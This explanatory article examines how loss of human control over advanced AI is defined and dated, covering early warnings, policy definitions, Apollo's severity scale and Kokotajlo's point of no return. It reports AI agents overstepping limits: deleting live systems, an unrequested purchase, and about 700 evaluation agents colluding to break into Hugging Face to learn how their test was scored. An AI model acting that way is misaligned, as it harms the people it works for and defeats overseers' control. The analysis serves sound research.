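# Forecasting when humans might lose control of advanced AI: what the threshold means and how it is dated

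## The question and the ideas it rests on

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers, officials and forecasters think this could happen within years, and some have estimated its probability or date. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years was about one in three.

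A person who gives that answer could be predicting any of several quite different events. A single program might copy itself onto rented computers where nobody can find it, while everything else goes on as before. A government might come to depend on automated systems that its officials no longer understand well enough to overrule. Or AI systems might hold decisive power over the whole world. Someone could reasonably think a runaway program very likely by 2036 and AI rule over the world very unlikely, and would then have no single answer to give.

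The worry is about 75 years old, and the people who first wrote about it did not all have the same event in mind.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

The British mathematician Alan Turing raised the matter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but said only that this would happen "at some stage". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark from the same year, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought the species would still feel humbled. This implies that people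 could control machines much cleverer than themselves as long as they could switch them off.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw a more mundane reason why the switch might not help, which is that machines are fast. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may be able to understand anything a machine does, given enough time, but they may not do so until long after the machine has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because no signal tells him where his limbs are. The operator can reach the switch but doesn't know when to use it. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Nothing in the factory is more intelligent than the owner, who still goes bankrupt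 on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener warned that people who use any machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Checkers programs of the late 1950s learned from the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener counted this as an escape from the programmer's completely effective control. By that standard, people lost control of a machine before 1960, so the date given for losing control depends heavily on how it is defined.

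The statistician I. J. Good added the idea that machines would build machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

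With that proviso, Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than expecting them to work out how themselves. Control then depends on the machine's cooperation, and control has to hold from the start because Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

Good also gave dates for the machine's arrival. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". He estimated the machine's cost from the number of neurons in the human cortex but showed no calculation for the year. In the 1965 paper he called the machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without it. He gave no date for the possibility that the machine would turn out not to be docile, and many later forecasts have the same gap.

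### Terms for present-day systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running programs, browsing the web or sending messages, and chooses each action itself. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves a person to decide whether to act on the answer. An agent may act without waiting for that decision, so Wiener's point about speed applies directly. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of an international expert report, agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

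Alignment is the degree to which the aims an AI system pursues match what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is a mismatch between the two. Developers train a large neural network on examples and rewards and then test how it behaves. Because they do not write its aims out directly, they can miss a mismatch. Misalignment differs from loss of control. People still control a misaligned system if they can reliably switch it off, but they do not control a system that nobody could correct if it began to behave badly, even if it behaves well now. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory had both problems, a badly chosen goal and no timely information.

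A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Much of the debate about control concerns what happens inside these companies, because of AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. This is a version of Good's idea that can happen gradually, so forecasters choose milestones along the way. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, includes a milestone called the Automated Coder, the full automation of coding. The project considers it reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone in the model is superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence.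 Both milestones measure ability, so a company could reach either one whether or not its systems were under control.

### How to read the numbers

A forecaster who is unsure of a date can spread the probability over many years and report a few points of the spread, called percentiles. In an example from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, someone gives 2028, 2032 and 2050 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which means they see a 10% chance that the event happens by 2028, a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2050. The 50th percentile is also called the median. Some respondents in the survey got the format wrong. Seventeen gave years in an order that makes no sense, and two more gave them exactly backwards.

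Some forecasters also think an event may never happen. A person who gives "never" a 20% chance has no 90th percentile year, because their probability that the event has happened by any given year never exceeds 80%. Twenty of the survey's respondents said that AI would never progress from human-level to superhuman systems, and anyone who computes a median year for the whole group has to decide how to count them.

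The one-in-three figure is a different kind of median, taken across people. At least half of those who answered gave a probability of 33% or less, so they thought AI would probably not operate outside human control within ten years. The figure is easy to misreport. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the think tank team that ran the survey, Tkeshelashvili describes respondents as "very confident" that this will happen.

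A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Forecasters often build an overall figure out of conditional ones. If S stands for the arrival of superintelligence by 2036 and L for a loss of control by then, the rule is:

P(L) = P(S) × P(L given S) + P(not S) × P(L given not S)

Two forecasters can give the same survey answer for different reasons. For example, Anna might give superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving, and put the chance of losing control at 60% if it arrives and 5% if it does not. Her total chance of losing control is 0.30 + 0.025, or about 33%. Ben might give superintelligence a 95% chance, and put the chance of losing control at 34% if it arrives and 5% if it does not, so his total is also about 33%. Evidence that AI progress was slowing would lower Anna's total considerably but might barely change Ben's. Research on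 whether people can control such a system at all could change Ben's total more than Anna's.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant yearly rate h, the chance over ten years is 1 − (1 − h)^10, and a total of 33% works out at a rate of about 3.9% a year. But the rate need not be constant. A rate of 1% a year for five years and then about 6.8% a year for the next five also gives 33% over the decade. The difference matters to anyone who has to prepare:

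| Yearly hazard rate | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% throughout | about 18% | about 33% |
| 1% for five years, then 6.8% | about 5% | about 33% |

Anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research and make control harder as a result has a reason to prefer the rising rate, though someone who thinks the danger lies in careless use of systems already on the market might not. Under either pattern, the chance of losing control within the decade is no more than even. At a constant 3.9% a year, the median is about 17 years away, so a one-in-three chance within ten years should not be read as a prediction that the event will come in ten years.

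### AI in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, while the methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect. Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with the pace of progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster reports predicting in mid-January how long a software task AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate during 2026. By early March, the forecast already looked clearly too cautious.

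### Condition, date and evidence

Anyone forecasting a loss of control over advanced AI has to say what would count as losing control, when that would first happen, and what evidence supports that date. People who quote a probability often give only part of this.

Published definitions of loss of control differ. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a situation in which an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), describes systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that escaped control for a weekend before engineers shut it down might meet the first definition but would hardly meet the second.

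Even people who agree on the condition can disagree about the date. The owner of Wiener's factory should have stopped production six months before he found out, and a forecaster could defensibly date the loss of control to either day. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Gardels quotes, says a "loss-of-control transition" is not sharp, so forecasters may have a range of years to choose from. The date also depends on when the forecast was made. The practitioners in the survey answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, so their ten years end in mid-2036. Anyone who repeats the figure in 2028 as a chance "within ten years" moves the end date to 2038.

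The evidence behind a date can be anything from a hunch to a fitted model. Good's date of 1978 was a guess. The survey figure rests on the judgement of people who know government and defence well, 87% of whom serve or have served in the US government, but they have no past losses of control over advanced AI from which to judge the odds. The AI Futures Project used measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. That is evidence about when AI could replace software engineers. Dating a loss of control also requires an argument about what AI systems would do with such abilities and whether people could still stop them.

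## What counts as losing control

Most published definitions of losing control of AI do not explain what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) pointed out this gap in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and proposed an account that draws on cybernetics, management theory and control engineering. Under their definition, which does not mention machines, a person or group is in control if they can set goals that they could plausibly reach and then reliably reach them, or "set and get goals" for short.

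The definition excludes outcomes that depend on luck and outcomes that would happen anyway. Someone who hopes to win the lottery may win, but cannot do so reliably. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get their wish without doing anything, so they do not control the sunrise. Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets a goal and "system" for whatever the entity uses to reach it. For example, a delivery company is an entity, and its system includes its trucks, drivers, routes and bonuses. Each driver is also an entity, whose goals may differ from the company's.

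### What a controller needs

Chin and colleagues think control has four requirements, any of which can be missing in an office heating system. Suppose a manager wants the office to stay within 2°C of 20°C. The manager has to be able to set that goal and to change it later. If the staff move out for the winter and nobody can change the setting, the heating will still work perfectly, but it will be warming an empty office.

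The heating also needs a control loop, which repeatedly senses the temperature, decides what to do and intervenes. A failure at any of these steps is enough to lose control. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could decide and intervene, but he learned of the problem six months late.

Requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, means having enough different responses to cope with whatever the surroundings produce. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. A heater set never to run at full power, to save fuel, will fail in a blizzard it could have handled. Similarly, an off switch that people will not use will fail to stop an AI that it could have stopped.

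Finally, if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must fit the system's overall goal well enough. If a driver steals the truck and everything in it, the driver is in control instead of the company. This kind of goal alignment is broader than the alignment of an AI system with its developers, because it also applies to staff, departments and suppliers.

The paper also defines control formally. Let f(g, s) be "yes" if g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of a goal g if it has a system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. It is in control in general if it only chooses pairs of goals and systems for which f(g, s) = yes. A company can therefore control the delivery of a parcel without controlling the truck that carries it, because it can send another truck if the first skids off the road.

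Control comes in degrees, so a claim that it has been lost is incomplete without specifying who lost it and to what degree. The Titanic would probably have stayed afloat if the iceberg had opened only four of its watertight compartments, but it opened five, and the crew lost the ship. The surviving passengers lost their luggage and arrived late, but they kept their lives, which mattered more to them.

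Losing control in this sense does not require a very intelligent machine. In December 2025 an AI coding agent at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, had a routine bug to fix. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage. On the goal-based account, Amazon lost control of whether its service kept running, although the agent gained nothing. Similarly, a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check loses control of its cases, even though no AI system takes charge of them. Chin and colleagues conclude that losses of control in their sense have been happening for a long time, and their examples include people missing trains and governments losing elections.

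Chin and colleagues' definition, which covers even missed trains, is too broad to identify which event a forecaster should date. They deliberately leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal, so the forecaster has to specify whose goal it is, what it is and how often it has to succeed. For example, a forecaster could date the failure of "OpenAI keeps its test agents inside the test in 9,999 runs out of 10,000", but not of "Humanity is in control". The definition is more useful for separating two events that forecasts tend to merge, losing control of an AI system and losing control of the things people want from the world. Writers often imply that one leads to the other, but Chin and colleagues complain that it is not always clear how.

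### Oversight and delegation

Oversight means being able to see and judge what a system is doing, while control also requires being able to change it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found that some definitions refer to losing control and others to losing oversight. In terms of the control loop, oversight covers sensing and some of the deciding, but not intervening. An engineer who reads a complete log of what an agent did overnight has good oversight of that work but had no control over it. Control without close oversight is also possible, as when a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without directing each sheep.

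Oversight can also exist formally without working in practice. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. According to Chin and colleagues, an AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments. Staff reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The company had the power to stop the campaign but didn't use it in time.

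People can hand over decisions on purpose and still be in control. A delivery company, for example, lets its drivers decide when to brake. Employers often get better work from researchers and analysts by letting them choose their own methods, so giving up control over details may strengthen control over the outcome. Whether handing a task to AI counts as a loss of control depends on whether somebody chose to hand it over and could take it back.

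The payments company Klarna took back customer service work it had given to AI. It had reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it slowed its hiring. Service then got much worse, especially on unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could do this because there were still people to hire. A company in a trade where nobody had practised the skill for ten years could have made the same decision and been unable to reverse it.

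Delegation can also lead to loss of control without anyone intending it. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners about how to detect AI systems outside human control. They found that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less carefully and lose track of what the agents have done. Authority then moves from the operators to the agents.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the current edition of the expert report that governments use as a reference, distinguishes passive loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI undermines human control, from active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine it. The report's main discussion covers only the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement by researchers, officials and company staff, includes both kinds and adds that people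 might deliberately release highly autonomous agents. It mentions existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and a fear among scientists of "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

Deliberately releasing such an agent still counts as a loss of control, because only the person who releases it chose to. Everyone else who might later want to stop the agent has lost that ability without being asked, so the question of who has lost control matters here as well.

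### Six definitions in law and policy

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Control therefore now counts as lost when people could regain it only at enormous expense. Stix and colleagues had asked whether the old wording covered this case. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the 2026 definition because that wording limits the subject to catastrophes, and treats "extremely costly" and "impossible" as separate classes of emergency. Neither the report nor the paper gives a figure for "extremely costly", so two forecasters could still apply the definition to different events.

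The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a much lower bar, which covers people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss need not be permanent or cause harm. In the fuller passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, the possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals modified, and AI systems that create or improve other AI models. The "or" makes it unclear whether losing one of the three abilities is enough, as when a company can shut a model down but cannot reliably direct it.

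Read literally, the Code's definition already fits ordinary failures. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. In another case, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They argue that the drafters cannot have meant such cases, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. That is a good legal argument about what companies have to assess, but if a forecaster quotes the words "reliably direct" without the rest of the Code, the definition still covers these failures.

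California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models must report. The statute does not define the term, and it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company could therefore lose all control of a model and have nothing to report under that heading until someone was injured or killed.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025, has the broadest wording of the six. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough, including acting contrary to instructions, breaking rules that operators have set, going beyond the intended scope, pursuing different goals and subverting shutdown. Only the last item, unpredictable behaviour, has to be "harmful to humanity", so on the plain reading a chatbot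 that answers in French after its operator has told it to use English has escaped control. A lawyer might argue that the phrase qualifies the whole list, since the last item begins with the word "otherwise".

In a report on emergency preparedness, the research organisation RAND describes loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". The failure must also lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. RAND refers to "oversight" where other definitions refer to "control", but it evidently means more than watching, since watching an AI does not constrain it.

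The Singapore Consensus of 2025 referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI" operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 version drops the mention of AGI (artificial general intelligence) and keeps the rest, so a system no longer has to resemble AGI to fit the description.

| Definition | AI it covers | Harm required | Hard to reverse | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
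| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose systems | No | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | One or more |
| EU Code of Practice | A general-purpose model | Not in the definition itself | No | One |
| California SB 53 | A frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No | One |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | An AI system | Only for one of seven behaviours | No | One |
| RAND | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | Potentially catastrophic consequences | No | One |
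| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Advanced systems | No | Yes, no clear path back | One or many |

None of the six requires AI to be more intelligent than people, though Stix and colleagues found other writers who tie loss of control to that level or to superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats abilities such as evading oversight and making long-term plans as causes of losing control. A loss of control would require AI systems with enough ability and a tendency to use it harmfully, and people who deploy them where they can do damage. Keeping ability out of the definition is sensible, because including it makes the date of losing control depend partly on the date of AGI.

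Whether humans have lost control can depend on whether the definition covers one system or many. A thousand banks might each be able to switch off their own trading system while no one could switch off all of them together. Anyone who examined one system at a time would find every bank in control.

Definitions also differ over who has to lose control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. If thieves stole a model and ran it for their own purposes, its developers would have lost control of it. The theft would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires a system to be outside "anyone's" control, because the thieves would control the model.

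### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition of loss of control that officials could act on and concluded that none existed. Definitions from older industries were of little use. In aviation, loss of control can mean leaving the intended flight path, and in nuclear regulation it can mean anything from a runaway chain reaction to a misplaced radioactive source. The team instead examined the events that writers on AI risk describe in detail.

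The team began with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. It selected the passages that explained step by step how an AI system could bring about some outcome, then kept those that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. The definitions came from the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the 2025 versions of the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios. The team then dropped any whose damage it could not estimate in dollars, either from an existing estimate for a similar disaster or from its own rough calculation. Twelve remained: four cases of human extinction, two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

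The team placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping any harmful process it has already started. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Scores run from 0 for damage of $1 to 100 for damage of $550 trillion. The team based its lower boundary on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion and scores about 71.

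These boundaries produce three degrees. Deviation covers events below the $1.4 billion line, which do limited harm and are easy to contain. Stix and colleagues do not count it as loss of control. Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, including eight of the 12 scenarios. Strict loss of control covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as the four extinctions.

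They base that exclusion partly on the graph. No concrete scenario fell below the line, so they infer that the term does not apply to smaller events. The inference is weak because they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, whose authors have little reason to describe an incident as small as a deleted database, and then dropped every scenario they could not price. Requiring a price may also have favoured extinction, which the team acknowledges is unusually easy to cost.

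The larger problem is that the scale measures harm rather than control. The graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, but the team used the same dollar estimate for both because the literature had too little on persistence for a separate estimate. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal. The team thinks severity and persistence are nearly equivalent in these scenarios, which may be true, but they can easily differ in others. A program that spread to computers all over the world and then did nothing might be impossible to remove and cause very little damage. It would be extremely persistent by the team's own definition, yet its dollar estimate would put it low on both axes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* restates the scheme as Deviation (low severity and low persistence), Bounded (high severity and low persistence), and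 Strict (high on both). None of these categories covers the idle program, which is low in severity and high in persistence.

The scale can also overstate a loss of control. If an AI system released a pathogen and engineers regained control by shutting the system down an hour later, the resulting pandemic could still put the event near the top of the graph.

The safety engineering method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI distinguishes a hazard, which is a state of a system that can lead to harm, from a loss, which is the harm itself. A system that has gone outside its safety limits is out of control whether or not any harm has happened yet. Stix and colleagues graded losses, while a forecaster who wants to date a loss of control is usually asking when the hazard begins. Barrett and colleagues also report a view that losing control is a harm in its own right, whatever follows, and a scale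 in dollars would not measure that harm.

The three degrees are meant to help officials decide what to prepare for, and the size of the damage may matter more for that purpose than the state of the controls. Stix and colleagues call their proxy imperfect and invite better ones. They treat the conditions that make a loss possible separately, calling them a "state of vulnerability".

Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment, however, because it was too uncertain for their method. This excludes gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI, possibly without any economic damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that a permanent loss of control could leave humanity alive but marginalised indefinitely. That outcome would be permanent, as Strict loss of control requires, but Stix and colleagues found only extinctions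 as examples of that category.

### Four cases

The best real test of these definitions so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

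The table compares that incident with three simpler cases. In the first, a chatbot ignores a guardrail (a rule about what it may say) but does no serious harm. In the second, a firm hands every decision to AI but keeps a working off switch. In the third, a system runs where nobody can stop it but has so far harmed no one.

| Definition | Chatbot ignores a guardrail | Hugging Face break-in | Firm delegates everything, keeps the switch | Harmless system nobody can stop |
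|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, at a low level | Yes, for both companies | Depends on whether people still set the goals | Only for people whose goals it blocks |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes, if losing one ability of three is enough | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | No, while the AI follows instructions | Only if it exceeds its scope or resists shutdown |
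| California SB 53 | No | Not without an injury | No | Not until it injures someone |
| RAND | No | Arguable | No | Not until the consequences could be catastrophic |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No, if regaining control was not extremely costly | No, unless using the switch would be ruinous | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | No | No, if there was a clear way to regain control | No | Yes |
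| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation, unless damage passed about $1.4 billion | No grade without harm | Deviation at most |

Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot's misbehaviour counts as losing control. Bollinger and colleagues accept that a chatbot that bypasses a guardrail is technically a loss of control, although they are looking for signs of something much more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that its loss-of-control scenarios are different from unintended behaviour by present-day systems.

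The Hugging Face agents were far more capable than such a chatbot, and they acted together against a real company. Hawley and Blumenthal's wording easily covers them, since no one at OpenAI intended the evaluation to include an attack on an outside platform. The goal-based account also fits, though the two companies failed at different goals. OpenAI failed to keep its agents inside a test, and Hugging Face failed to keep intruders out. METR could investigate the break-in as a past event within weeks, which suggests that it doesn't meet any definition requiring control to be extremely costly or impossible to regain. The incident may still be good evidence that a more serious loss of control is coming.

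Suppose a firm has an off switch for an AI that runs its payroll, orders, deliveries and accounts, and no employee remembers how to do any of these. Pressing the switch would stop the AI but bankrupt the firm within days, which makes it hard to judge whether the firm has lost control. Under the 2025 wording of the International AI Safety Report, pressing the switch is a clear path to regaining control. Under the 2026 wording, that path may be "extremely costly", so the revision could change the firm's classification from in control to not in control, provided that its AI already counts as operating outside anyone's control. Chin and colleagues would ask what the firm will do as well as what it can do. A working switch adds nothing to the managers' control in practice if they would never press it.

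The two definitions disagree in the opposite direction about a harmless system that nobody can stop. It clearly meets the EU wording, because nobody can shut it down. On the goal-based account, people may have lost very little, because Chin and colleagues hold that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. How reassuring this is depends on how long the system stays harmless, and their account has no special category for a danger that has not yet interfered with anyone's goals.

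A hypothetical case shows how the date depends on the definition. In 2028 an agent copies itself to computers that no one can reach. It does no harm until 2030, when it disrupts a power grid, kills several people and causes $5 billion of damage. Governments finally remove it in 2032 at enormous expense. Under the EU wording, loss of control occurs in 2028. Under SB 53 and Apollo's Bounded category, it occurs in 2030. Strict loss of control never occurs. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal wording, control had already been lost by 2025, when the coding system wiped the database.

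The International AI Safety Report's definition also dates the loss of control to 2028, but only because of what happened afterwards. If an engineer had found an easy way to remove the agent in 2029, regaining control would have been neither impossible nor extremely costly, and the same escape would not have counted. Under any definition that includes irreversibility, people living through 2028 would have to predict how hard recovery would be before they could tell whether control had been lost.

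The same uncertainty affects published forecasts. AI systems were already acting against their instructions when the 2026 survey of national security practitioners opened, so any respondent who had the Hawley–Blumenthal wording in mind should have answered 100%, not one in three.

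## The point of no return and the visible takeover

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, rather than the takeover itself. He defined this as the point after which people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. It could come years before AI systems rule anyone, and years before milestones that forecasters often try to date, such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or a doubling of the world economy within four years.

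Kokotajlo was thinking about how people plan their careers. Someone who starts a six-year doctorate in AI safety in 2027 would finish in 2033, three years before a takeover they expect in 2036. But if the point of no return comes in 2032, the doctorate ends a year too late. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made the same argument about catastrophes in general, using climate change as his example. Ord argues that its effects arrive so late that people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the disaster.

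### Kokotajlo's three examples

In one example, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build their own agents, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. They will release these agents, and only another unaligned system will be strong enough to oppose them. The conquest may take years, but Kokotajlo considers the point of no return to have already passed.

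Under most of the definitions in the previous section, nobody has lost control of an AI system at this stage, because the dangerous agent is still contained and the rivals haven't finished theirs. But the developer no longer has any way to stop its competitors. The example therefore depends heavily on the size of the developer's lead. With a two-year lead, the developer might persuade a government to intervene, and the contained agent would then be a frightening warning rather than a point of no return.

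In another example, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and begin to speed it up, while their abilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. So many people profit from AI that any proposal to slow down, or to keep AI out of positions of power, meets too much political opposition. The AI systems themselves don't resist, and a movement that started earlier might have succeeded.

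In the remaining example, which needs the least capable AI, systems that are good at persuasion and not much else have made politics so tribal that neither governments nor AI companies will take the risk seriously. Factions with more money and data have better persuasion tools and hold everyone's attention. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people worried about AI breaks up or gets worse at seeking the truth. If he is right, the point of no return could arrive before any system could run a laboratory or a power grid. It would also be very hard to recognise, because people were complaining that politics was too tribal to deal with serious problems long before chatbots existed.

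### Three dates and their order

Apollo Research's "state of vulnerability" marks a different moment. Stix and colleagues say it exists when a sufficiently advanced AI system has, or could get by itself, enough ability and access to resources, permissions and opportunities to act that it would cause a loss of control once triggered. They compare it to a bomb that lacks only a spark. People can create this state, for instance by giving an advanced system a military role to keep up with a rival. An AI system can also create it by exploiting a security flaw to get resources nobody meant it to have.

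In Stix and colleagues' account, a malfunction triggers the loss of control. It may be misalignment, or it may be what they call a pure malfunction, in which the system fails without being misaligned. They give the example of GPT-3, which explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a certain very rare string of characters. Solving alignment would not remove such failures, because people usually discover them only when they happen, and nobody can prove in advance that a complex system has none left. They conclude that once society is in a state of vulnerability, "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that loss of control will probably follow sooner or later unless safeguards prevent it indefinitely.

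The conclusion depends on how the yearly risk changes. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is about 63%. If better safeguards halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues argue that every new ability, permission or use changes the risk again, which is a reason to doubt such a steady fall. But pure malfunction explains a disaster better than it explains a takeover. A faulty system could black out a country before anyone reacted, which might qualify as Bounded loss of control, but a fault alone would not make the system resist engineers who came to repair it.

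| Date | First day on which... | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a state of vulnerability | an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something set it off | Yes, by withdrawing access while they still can |
| Point of no return | people can no longer significantly change whether AI ends up outside human control | No, by definition |
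| Visible takeover | AI systems openly hold decisive power over the world against human wishes | Only if people could later overthrow them |

These dates need not come in the order of the table. Kokotajlo's contained agent has no access to anything while it stays in its box, so the point of no return comes first. The state of vulnerability begins when the rivals release their systems, and the takeover follows years later. The persuasion example has the same order but a longer wait. In the booming economy, vulnerability may well come first, because companies give AI systems access to important things while critics still have a chance of stopping them.

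A sudden takeover would come almost immediately after the point of no return. Suppose a company gives a capable, misaligned system broad access in March, and the system seizes power within a week in June. The company could have withdrawn the access at any time before that week. If a regulator had forced it to do so in May, the state of vulnerability would have ended without a takeover. A forecaster therefore can't get from one date to another by subtracting a standard number of years.

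### Whether there is a single point

A reader who replied to Kokotajlo's essay objected that a point of no return depends on what people have available to prevent the outcome. In the reader's example, a 1 kg ball dropped from rest has a momentum of 9.8 × t after t seconds. A net that can absorb 19.6 units of momentum can stop the ball at any time in the first two seconds, and a net that can absorb 29.4 can stop it in the first three, so the ball's point of no return can't be found by studying the ball alone.

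The same reader doubted that influence over AI would disappear at one identifiable moment. On this view, people lost some influence when OpenAI was founded, some when Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem, and some even when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Someone pessimistic about alignment should think most of the loss has already happened.

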